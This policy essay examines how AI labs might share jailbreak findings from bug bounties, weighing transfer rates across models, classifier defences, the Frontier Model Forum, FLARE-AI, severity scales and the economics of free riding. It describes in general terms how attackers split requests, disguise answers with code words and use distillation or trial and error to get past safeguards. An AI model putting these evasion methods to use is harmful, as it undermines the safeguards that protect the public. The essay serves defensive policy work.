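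People don't need much skill to use public jailbreaks on different models. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tried 70 of them on 15 open-weight models. Sixteen worked at least 60% of the time on average, but the models answered about 44% of the harmful requests with no jailbreak, so the jailbreaks made less difference than the 60% figure suggests. One of the best general jailbreaks worked only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20B, and somebody who tested only that one might have thought the model was secure. A simple program that learned by trial and error which jailbreaks suited that model succeeded 49% of the time.

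The program could also use what it learned on one model against another. After it practised on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, its choices worked 87% of the time on one with 27 billion, two percentage points less than when it practised on the larger model itself. Choices it learned on Llama 3.1 8B worked 21% of the time on xAI's commercial model Grok. The Grok figure is hard to interpret, because the researchers found that results varied with the model's settings and even the time of day, and Grok might have answered some of the requests without a jailbreak.

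The most relevant finding for paid programmes comes from research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave, which they cite together. Combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The developers of all four could have read about these techniques, and the other two models apparently had safeguards that withstood the combinations. So a type of attack can be common knowledge and still threaten only some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the same combinations broke both of the weaker models, so the finding is better evidence that those models were vulnerable to the same types of attack than that they were vulnerable to the same exact prompts.

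It also suggests that a jailbreak's value to other labs depends on how new it is. A lab whose model is vulnerable to well-known techniques could find most of its problems without seeing anyone's bounty reports. A lab that has already dealt with those techniques has more to learn from a new pattern, if the pattern works on its model.

Prompt injection contests provide a different kind of comparison, because many people attack several labs' models in the same scenarios. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every main scenario but Claude Opus 4.5 in only about a third. Because Gemini failed in every scenario, its overlap with Claude's failures was inevitable and doesn't show that the same prompt worked on both models. The results are consistent with Gemini being generally weaker, which would affect how many copied attacks work on it.

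The contest also produced some evidence about patterns, since its most successful strategy seems nearly the same as one GPT-Red used against OpenAI's own models. Gray Swan tried contest attacks on newer models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, and the results suggest that attacks can stay useful against models other than the ones they were first used on.

### Do defences carry over?

There is much less evidence about defences. None of these researchers tested one lab's fix on another lab's model. Labs would learn more about the value of sharing from such a test than from another count of successful jailbreaks.

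The answer probably depends on what the defence takes as input. A classifier that reads only the text of prompts and answers, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, could in principle guard any company's model. Anthropic's newer probe uses the numbers that Claude computes internally, and another lab's model would compute different ones. That lab could still train its own probe on the same examples of attacks.

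Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If so, a lab may not need a competitor's classifier, or even all of its attack data. A handful of examples might be enough if they are varied enough to make the pattern clear, since a classifier would learn little from near-copies of one prompt.

Angell and colleagues also favour separate classifiers over safeguards trained into the model itself. They argue that an attacker can use distillation to build a close imitation of the model, practise attacks on it, and so learn to get around those safeguards.

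But a general-purpose classifier won't necessarily recognise a new pattern. Lin and colleagues ran the prompts from their multi-turn attack through three classifiers that anyone can download. Two from Meta caught 5% and 9%, and WildGuard caught 42.5%. All three did somewhat better against an older multi-turn attack, catching 9.5%, 22% and 49% respectively. These classifiers checked only the prompts. A lab that also checks the answers would probably catch more, because an answer can be plainly harmful even when the conversation before it looks innocent.

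Using another lab's defence can also cause more problems for some labs than for others. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks some harmless coding requests, which is a minor problem for a general chatbot but a serious one for a company that sells mainly to programmers. Such a company might want Anthropic's examples of the attack but would need to choose its own threshold for blocking.

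## How do findings reach rival labs?

Labs probably learn about flaws in each other's models mainly through published research and a private agreement among six American companies. Outsiders know that those companies have exchanged jailbreaks, but not how many, how new they were or how quickly the companies shared them. A researcher who sells a jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't warn other labs herself, because she has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

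### Published papers

A paper can reach every lab, including those that have no contact with its authors. In its papers on its classifiers, for example, Anthropic described how attackers were splitting requests into scattered pieces and disguising answers, and explained how to build a classifier that looks for both. But authors usually leave out working prompts, so another lab has to write its own examples of the attack. Papers can also arrive late. Anthropic announced its first classifier bounty in August 2024 and published the results the following year.

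Some outside testers warn developers before they publish, because attackers also read papers. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the independent evaluator Transluce treats universal jailbreaks like security flaws and gives developers advance notice when that is likely to reduce harm.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

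Under the terms set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, about people trying to break into or manipulate models, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as generating training data to close a known gap, improving defences against a known attack, and looking for weaknesses in their own systems. So a lab could produce variants of a rival's jailbreak and train a classifier on them, but it couldn't use the report to make its product more capable in general.

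In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories". The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on how models should answer biology and hacking questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. By May, the Forum credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies.

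The Forum gave no numbers or examples, so this is weak evidence that bounty findings in particular reach other labs. A jailbreak repository could contain recent bounty reports or old prompts from the internet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use the channel. The Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks shared and the typical delay without revealing the jailbreaks themselves.

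The agreement is voluntary, so a member can presumably keep a finding to itself. It also leaves out SpaceXAI and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Forum plans to try sharing findings with other leading developers. This could help labs with weaker safeguards, but only if they have staff who will act on the reports.

The law may also limit what companies share. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum told a committee of the US House of Representatives that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows. The Forum also worries about laws that require companies to report incidents to regulators, because companies would share less if telling other labs about a flaw triggered a duty to report it. That is a good reason to exempt minor flaws and near misses from mandatory reporting, but a weak reason to exempt a jailbreak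 that somebody has used to cause serious harm.

Labs also share information with the US government. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes checklists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for reporting vulnerabilities and ongoing attacks. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped write them. Meserole adds that many leading developers have their own voluntary channels with the government. It is unclear how often a jailbreak that one lab reports to officials reaches another lab.

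### Testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety evaluations of each other's models. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The companies tested for problems such as false statements and prompt injection, and the results were mixed.

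Direct testing can show whether a jailbreak works on another lab's model, which sharing the prompt alone does not. A lab that has just bought a jailbreak could try it on a competitor's model the same day and report the result along with the prompt. It would need permission, because developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful outputs. It would also need to repeat the tests regularly, since a model that resists current jailbreaks may be vulnerable to new ones.

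### When a researcher wants to warn several labs

Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's biology bounty finds a universal jailbreak for Claude and suspects it also works on ChatGPT. Anthropic forbids disclosure outside its programme without consent, and OpenAI's NDA is similarly broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these agreements leave it legally unclear whether she can report the jailbreak to a second lab.

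Anthropic's wording seems fairly clear that a researcher can't give another lab a jailbreak she found during the programme, because that lab is outside the programme. It is less clear about a technique she knew before she signed, or one she later develops separately on ChatGPT. She could ask for consent to share, but neither lab publishes how often it agrees. Anthropic can share her submission itself, so the finding could still reach OpenAI through the Forum, but Anthropic decides whether to share it and she may never learn what it decided.

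Researchers who use Anthropic's unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. There is no equivalent channel for biological jailbreaks, so a researcher who finds one has to choose between a possible reward and the freedom to warn other labs.

Researchers who haven't signed anything can report a flaw to as many companies as they like. In June 2026, for example, the security company LayerX disclosed a way to bypass the guardrails of AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem, so one outsider's finding apparently led to repairs at competing firms.

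Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Personal contacts help, though not always enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that labs listen to findings from FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws.

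### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a free tool that tries to replace the separate forms for reporting AI flaws with one. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports.

Eight of the reporting systems surveyed, including ones at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws the competitors' models might also have. For Anthropic, they examined the general form for reporting security vulnerabilities, not the jailbreak bounty, so the survey doesn't show what happens to the findings Anthropic pays for.

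The researchers then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Security researchers also used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had found before. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only six fields and offers up to 30.

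The researcher first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it on purpose. The form then shows only the questions that apply, and produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It also lists suggested recipients based on the systems she names, and she chooses which of them get the report. If she has seen a jailbreak work on both Claude and Gemini, she can send the report to both Anthropic and Google.

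However, she may have tested only Claude. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University who advised the project, points out that people who report a flaw usually don't check whether other companies' products share it. FLARE-AI can't fix this by itself, but it can send the report to someone who will check.

No leading lab appears to have announced that it accepts reports from FLARE-AI. When Zhu and colleagues released the tool on July 1, 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they didn't name. Longpre and colleagues write that several of the organisations they worked with had committed to connect to it, but they don't say whether these included any labs. They also defer the question of whether the tool gets flaws fixed faster.

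The clearest working connection is to CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon, which can receive reports from FLARE-AI through its online system, VINCE. Specialists there review the report and, if it seems serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public label for a known software vulnerability.

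This process works best when many companies use a product with the same defect, and it fits jailbreaks of hosted models less well. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model often can't see which version they have, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed. In 2024, they could point to only two CVE numbers for machine learning models.

### Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is

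A lab that receives a jailbreak has to decide whether to act on it immediately. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, drafted with companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could help by giving everyone the same way to describe the danger. Using the scale, Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same, or an expert must sort good answers from bad |
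| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The user needs a lot of time or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

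The total gives one of five levels: none, low, medium, high or critical. Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, however broad or easy it is. Staff can't lower the final level, but they can raise it if they think the score understates the risk, for example because the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

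Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment, so a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but scores zero today. This is a sensible way to measure how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but it makes a jailbreak's score depend on what rival labs release. Suppose a jailbreak of one lab's model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If a second lab then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the jailbreak's score falls to zero, although the first model is as easy to break as before. If both labs used the scale to decide what to fix, each could cite the other's model as a reason to do nothing.

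A lab also can't simply reuse another lab's score for a jailbreak. The same technique may get expert-level help from one model and beginners' mistakes from another, so the receiving lab has to score it again on its own model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to labs grading themselves. They say a flaw one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. They want labs to publish grading rules that an outside expert could apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A lab could overrule the expert only with senior managers' approval, and would publish how often it did so.

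The dispute over Fable 5 supports their objection. Anthropic called the Amazon researchers' finding minor because weaker models could do the same thing, and it then made a similar comparison central to its scale. The comparison may well be right, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge of it, having lost its newest model for 19 days. Cattell and colleagues had proposed an independent panel to settle such disputes in 2024.

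The published scale is still labeled an early draft, although Anthropic was already using its "critical" level in September to describe test results for Fable 5.1. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so labs have no similar scale for biological jailbreaks, which are the ones they pay for.

### What the receiving lab has to do

The lab receiving a jailbreak report first has to find out whether the jailbreak works on its own model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model version and whether the person used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most forms only have a field for the model's name. When a jailbreak comes from another lab, even a complete report is about the other lab's product, so the receiving lab has to try the prompt on each version of its own model.

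It also has to try more than once, because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works on 15% of attempts, a lab that tries it five times has a 44% chance of seeing no success at all. With 19 attempts, its chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - 0.85^{19} \approx 0.95$$

Running the attempts takes few resources, but for a biological jailbreak an expert has to check whether the answers are correct. If the exact prompt fails, the lab should also try rewording it.

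Next, the lab needs more examples, because a classifier trained on one prompt may learn only its wording. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues used a language model to write many variations on a few known jailbreaks, then trained a classifier on them. Given one example of each type of attack, the classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks less like the examples by a factor of more than 15.

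That strongly supports the idea that a few examples can block a whole class of jailbreaks, but the attacks came from a prepared set. An attacker who knows about the new classifier can keep changing the attack until something works. The more recent evidence, from Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, has the same weakness.

Examples also won't help much if a classifier lacks the information it needs, as happened when code words defeated Anthropic's original answer classifier. A lab with the same design would have to redesign its classifier, which costs far more than retraining it.

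The receiving lab then has to decide which examples its classifier should block. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. It also blocks a large share of less risky requests to leave what it calls a safety margin. OpenAI has a programme that gives trusted security professionals more access, so it might want to allow some of the requests that Anthropic labels as harmful. It would have to relabel Anthropic's examples before training on them, or its classifier would apply Anthropic's policy instead of its own.

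Finally, the lab has to check for over-refusal on its own users' requests. If the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.05% of them, a lab that handles 10 million requests a day would turn away 5,000 more harmless ones each day. A test of 5,000 harmless requests would show only two or three extra refusals, so the lab could easily miss the increase without a much larger test.

A flaw found by another lab therefore costs less to deal with than one a lab finds itself, but it still costs something. In the earlier worked example, the lab spent $69,000 on each flaw, $49,000 to find it and $20,000 to fix it. A lab that learned of the flaw from a competitor would avoid the $49,000. If an engineer then spent two weeks at $100 an hour reproducing the jailbreak and relabelling examples, that would add $8,000. The total would be $28,000, about two-fifths of what the first lab paid. If the second lab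 had to redesign its classifier, the saving might be almost nothing relative to the total cost.

### Should an independent body pass findings on?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would collect jailbreaks and share them with every affected lab. It would vet researchers, accept reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would then notify the labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the labs a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. It could also store shared examples securely so that labs could train classifiers on them. Participating labs would fund the rewards.

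The idea builds on earlier proposals. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from the Stanford University research centre CRFM, called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standard reports to everyone affected. According to Knight, three members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2026 that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, set standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them.

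Meserole argues that governments should build on existing channels because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. The Forum has a head start, since its six members have already agreed what they may share and have begun sharing it. But its agreement doesn't give outside researchers a place to send jailbreaks, a neutral grade or the right to publish after a fix, as a clearinghouse would. A clearinghouse could collect reports from outsiders, and the Forum could pass them among its members.

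Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. If each recipient has a chance $p$ of leaking a jailbreak before everyone has fixed it, and the recipients are independent, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a report, a made-up figure, the risk of a leak would rise from 1% with one recipient to about 6% with six and 11% with twelve. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which removes that target, but every organisation that receives a report still has a copy. A clearinghouse that held shared training examples would need much stronger security.

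A clearinghouse could reduce the risk of leaks by first testing each jailbreak on several labs' models, then sending the full prompt only to the labs whose models it works on. Sending it to a lab whose model resists the jailbreak would create another possible leak and prevent little harm. Those labs could instead receive a general description of the pattern, which would let them check for variants. Labs would have to let the clearinghouse test their models, including with questions about weapons.

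It is hard to decide when to publish a jailbreak because labs fix them at different speeds. If five labs fix one in three weeks and a sixth takes six months, publishing after three weeks exposes the sixth lab's model, but waiting removes the pressure on that lab to hurry. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because people who have downloaded one can keep using the vulnerable version forever. A fixed deadline is probably the best compromise for publishing general descriptions of a jailbreak, but a working prompt for biological weapons should stay secret for as long as it works on any capable model.

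A clearinghouse would also have to handle the volume of reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that a flood of minor reports is one of the main challenges for systems like FLARE-AI. If a tool sends a bad report to a dozen organisations, each may have to triage it. If a single team checked each report before passing it on, the labs could avoid repeating that work.

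## Does a lab lose by helping its rivals?

A lab usually loses little by helping its rivals. If it tells a rival about a jailbreak, it still has the fix it paid for, so sharing doesn't in itself leave it worse off. It can still lose if the rival's safer model wins customers, if the report leaks, or if attackers come back because the rival's model is no longer easier to misuse. A bigger threat to bounties is that labs may stop paying for their own testing once they receive other labs' reports. This theory comes from ordinary computer security, and nobody has published data that would test it on AI labs.

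### Free riding between firms that don't compete

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each want to protect their data. Firm $i$ spends $x_i$ on security and loses $L_i$ if somebody breaks in. The other firm, $j$, passes on a share $\theta_j$ of what it learns from its own spending. Firm $i$ then chooses its spending to minimise its total expected cost,

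$$P_i(x_i,\ \theta_j x_j)\,L_i + x_i$$

where $P_i$ is the chance of a break-in. This chance falls as either firm spends more, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends $6.7 million and gets the other $3.3 million of protection from its partner, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

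But each firm could do even better by not sharing while the other still shares. If the first firm stops sharing, the second has to go back to spending $10 million. The first still receives half the benefit of that spending, so it can cut its own to $5 million. Sharing hurts the first firm only indirectly, by letting the second spend less and therefore have less to share in return. The second firm has the same reason to stop, so with no outside incentive the only stable outcome is that neither firm shares and both spend $10 million again.

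Under other assumptions, sharing can make firms more or less secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it loses to the extra risk. With a jailbreak for biological weapons, the public would bear most of that extra risk.

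Some of these assumptions fit AI labs poorly. Gordon and colleagues assume that each firm's losses don't depend on what happens to the other, but they note that a firm has a further reason not to share if it profits from its rival's break-ins. They also assume that each firm knows how much the other shares before it sets its budget. A lab can count the jailbreaks its rival sends, but it probably can't tell how many the rival withheld. Another lab's report can replace a lab's own testing only if the jailbreak works on both models.

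### How competition can encourage sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) found that competition can make firms less secretive.

In their model, two firms sell similar products. They decide how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set prices. When one firm shares, the other firm's customers feel safer and buy more. The firm that shares also risks leaks, which put off some of its own customers.

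A lab can profit from sharing information that wins customers for a rival, because a rival with more demand will charge more, which lets the lab raise its own price too. Suppose that each firm's sales equal 100, minus its own price in dollars, plus half its rival's price, and that production costs nothing. Each firm charges about $67. One of them then shares information that adds 10 to its rival's demand and, because of leaks, takes 1 from its own. The rival raises its price to about $72, the sharer raises its own slightly, and the sharer's profit rises by 2.4%.

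If the products were less alike, so that a firm's sales rose by only a tenth of any increase in its rival's price instead of half, the same sharing would cut the sharer's profit by about 1%. This is why Gal-Or and Ghose expect more sharing in more competitive industries. They also expect larger firms to share more. They find that when one firm shares more, the other shares and invests more in response, instead of free riding.

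The result depends on how the shared information affects the rival. If sharing lowers demand for the rival's product, the firms share nothing. If it lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, the rival can cut its prices, which makes sharing less attractive.

AI labs do sell fairly close substitutes, but the mechanism also requires customers to know about the sharing and care about it, which is doubtful. The labs exchange jailbreaks in private, so a ChatGPT subscriber is unlikely to feel safer because Anthropic sent OpenAI one. A bank choosing a model for its staff might ask about sharing, but no published evidence shows that it affects sales.

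The model also predicts that labs will guard their classifier designs more closely than their jailbreaks, because a jailbreak report saves a rival a one-off search, while a cheaper classifier saves it money on every request. That seems wrong for at least one lab, Anthropic, which published its cheaper classifier design but keeps its bounty reports secret. Anthropic has a good safety reason to keep the reports secret, but the model leaves it out.

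### An example with two labs

Suppose Lab A's bounty costs $0.8 million and yields fixes worth $1 million to the lab, a net gain of $0.2 million. Lab A shares its reports with Lab B. Each finding has a 40% chance of helping Lab B, which spends $0.1 million on checking and adapting them. All these figures are made up. Lab B gains

$$0.4 \times \$1 \text{ million} - \$0.1 \text{ million} = \$0.3 \text{ million}$$

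Lab B therefore gains more than Lab A, which paid for the programme. This may annoy Lab A's managers, but it gives them no financial reason to close the programme, since Lab A would lose its own gain of $0.2 million.

Lab A's decision changes if Lab B also has a bounty and shares the results. If Lab B's reports already cover 40% of what Lab A would find, Lab A's own programme adds fixes worth only $0.6 million but still costs $0.8 million, so Lab A ends it. With these figures, the programme stops being worthwhile once the overlap passes 20%.

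If both labs face the same costs and benefits, their net gains in millions of dollars are as follows.

| | Lab B runs a bounty | Lab B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A runs a bounty** | A gains 0.2, B gains 0.2 | A gains 0.2, B gains 0.3 |
| **Lab A doesn't** | A gains 0.3, B gains 0.2 | Neither gains |

When both labs run a bounty, each independently finds everything useful in the other's reports, so it ignores those reports and saves the cost of adapting them.

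Each lab wants somebody to run a bounty but would prefer the other to pay for it. If only one lab runs a bounty, their combined gain is $0.5 million, slightly more than the $0.4 million when both do, because they avoid duplicated work. But the fixes are worth $1.4 million instead of $2 million, so the public and one lab's users are less protected.

The labs could also end up with no bounty. If they decide separately and can't predict each other, in equilibrium each runs one with a probability of two-thirds. Running a bounty earns $0.2 million for certain, and waiting earns $0.3 million two-thirds of the time, which also averages $0.2 million. The chance that both wait is one in nine.

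The 40% figure is used here to represent both how useful a rival's report is to Lab A and how much it weakens Lab A's reason to run its own bounty. A report can be very useful to Lab A without weakening that reason, as long as Lab A would never have found the jailbreak itself. Labs could keep the overlap between their reports low by specialising. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, so their reports probably overlap more than they would if one lab paid for biology and the other for hacking.

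### Attackers who switch models

An attacker who can't get past Claude's safeguards can try another company's model. So far we have ignored this and assumed that the number of attacks on each lab doesn't depend on what the other lab does.

Suppose a jailbreak works on both Lab A's and Lab B's models, and 20 people want to use it to do harm. If neither lab fixes it, half use each model. If only Lab A fixes it, they all use Lab B's. If both fix it, suppose a quarter of them find another way in and split evenly between the two models.

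| | Attacks through Lab A | Attacks through Lab B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab fixes the flaw | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only Lab A fixes it | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Both labs fix it | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Lab A does best when it fixes the flaw and its rival doesn't. Lab A's own records make the fix look like a complete success, even though the total number of attacks hasn't changed. Sharing the report with the rival would prevent 15 attacks but bring 2.5 back to Lab A, so a lab that considered only its own interests would keep the report to itself.

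Lab A might still share if attacks through Lab B's model also hurt it, for example because they lead the government to restrict the whole industry. Let $k$ be the cost to Lab A of an attack through Lab B, as a fraction of the cost of an attack through its own model. Keeping the report costs Lab A $20k$, and sharing it costs $2.5 + 2.5k$. Sharing is cheaper when

$$k > \frac{2.5}{17.5} \approx 0.14$$

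So a fairly small shared cost is enough, but the suspension of Fable 5 doesn't settle how large that cost is in practice. The government's controls applied only to Anthropic's two models, which left competitors free to serve Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic responded by calling for binding rules that would apply equally to every leading developer, so the episode could still cost its rivals.

Lab B would gain much more from the report than Lab A would lose by sharing it. Once Lab A has fixed the flaw, Lab B faces 20 attacks instead of 10, and the report would spare it 17.5 of them. Sharing would expose Lab A to 2.5 more attacks. If Lab B gave Lab A something worth more than that in return, such as reports of its own, both labs would be better off.

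The easiest model to misuse may belong to neither lab. Meserole warned Congress that when someone trains a model on a leading lab's outputs and releases it openly, attackers get much of the capability without the safeguards. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Sharing between leading labs does the public little good if a model without safeguards can already be used to do the same harm, so it helps most with abilities that only a few labs' models have.

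Sharing might also deter attackers from the whole group. Fisher (2003) reported on a Harvard model in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. This is plausibly because an attacker can't reuse the same method on the next member. If this holds for AI labs, sharing would drive attackers towards labs outside the group, giving those labs a reason to join. Fisher added that the researchers didn't expect many of the benefits to arrive soon.

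### What else could a lab lose?

A lab with strong safeguards may see them as a selling point and not want to help a rival catch up. Helping a rival would seriously hurt the lab only if customers chose models partly for their resistance to jailbreaks, and nobody has published evidence that they do. Many users probably notice over-refusal more than jailbreak resistance.

A lab that shares a report also reveals to a competitor that its safeguards failed. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits this problem by allowing members to use what they receive only for safety and security. A rival that mentioned the jailbreak in a sales pitch would break the agreement. Even so, the Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

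Leaks have damaged this kind of trust before. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT/CC. The security company NGSS accused CERT/CC of passing reports to third parties who might compete with NGSS, and stopped working with it. Separately, a hacker intercepted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted them to a public mailing list. A leaked jailbreak could do more damage, since people may be able to use it without technical skill.

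### Is sharing jailbreaks legal?

Competition law probably allows labs to exchange jailbreaks, but recent arguments about a different kind of cooperation may make their lawyers nervous. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Anthropic's chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down and asked the government to help labs cooperate.

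Gold (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill. A few days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

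These disputes concern a slowdown, which would limit what customers can buy, whereas telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The six Forum members have also been sharing information under an agreement their lawyers helped write.

Even a small legal risk can deter a company from sharing if it gains little by doing so. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needs special protection or fits within existing law. Clear guidance that covers only sharing information about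 flaws would remove most of the worry without settling the argument about a slowdown.

A sharing group brings competitors together regularly, and Gal-Or and Ghose warn that its members could use it to fix prices. In the earlier pricing example, two firms that colluded would charge $100 instead of $67, and each would sell a quarter less. Labs can exchange jailbreaks without discussing prices or release dates, and an agreement should forbid both topics.

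### Reciprocal agreements

The simplest remedy for free riding is for each lab to share only with labs that share in return. Lab B then can't use Lab A's reports without sharing its own, and each lab has a reason to keep looking for flaws.

Each member's contribution is hard to measure. A lab could meet a quota with old jailbreaks from the internet, so the agreement would have to credit only reports that are new to the other members. Strict exchange would also shut out the labs that most need help. A jailbreak found in a weak model often fails on a strong one, so a lab with poor safeguards has little to offer, yet attackers are most likely to move to its model. Stronger labs may do better to send it their most serious reports without requiring any in return.

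Gordon and colleagues suggest a more elaborate scheme. Each member pays a charge equal to the other members' actual losses and receives a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone spent and shared the ideal amount. If everyone does so, the charges and payments cancel out on average. In theory, this gives every firm the right incentive, but the group has to know how spending affects each member's risk and verify each member's losses. Labs can't do either for jailbreaks, and a single severe incident could produce a charge that no member could pay.

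### Jointly funded bounties

Labs could instead pay for one bounty that covers all their models, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. In the two-lab example, separate bounties cost $1.6 million. Suppose a joint one skips the 40% of the second lab's work that duplicates the first's, and that costs fall in proportion. It would cost

$$\$0.8 \text{ million} + 0.6 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} = \$1.28 \text{ million}$$

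Each lab pays $0.64 million, spends another $0.1 million adapting reports, and gets fixes worth $1 million. Its net gain is $0.26 million, compared with $0.2 million from running its own bounty. Both models also get the full set of fixes.

But a lab that stays out while the other pays and shares its findings still gains $0.3 million. The joint bounty therefore needs a benefit that only contributors receive. The fund could warn every affected lab about the most dangerous flaws, since it would be reckless to withhold a working jailbreak for biological weapons from a lab whose model it breaks. It could reserve its training data and less urgent reports for the labs that pay.

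Competitors at least occasionally split costs, as the four sponsors of Gray Swan's October 2026 contest did. But a contest is easier to fund than a standing bounty, because each sponsor knows in advance what it will spend.

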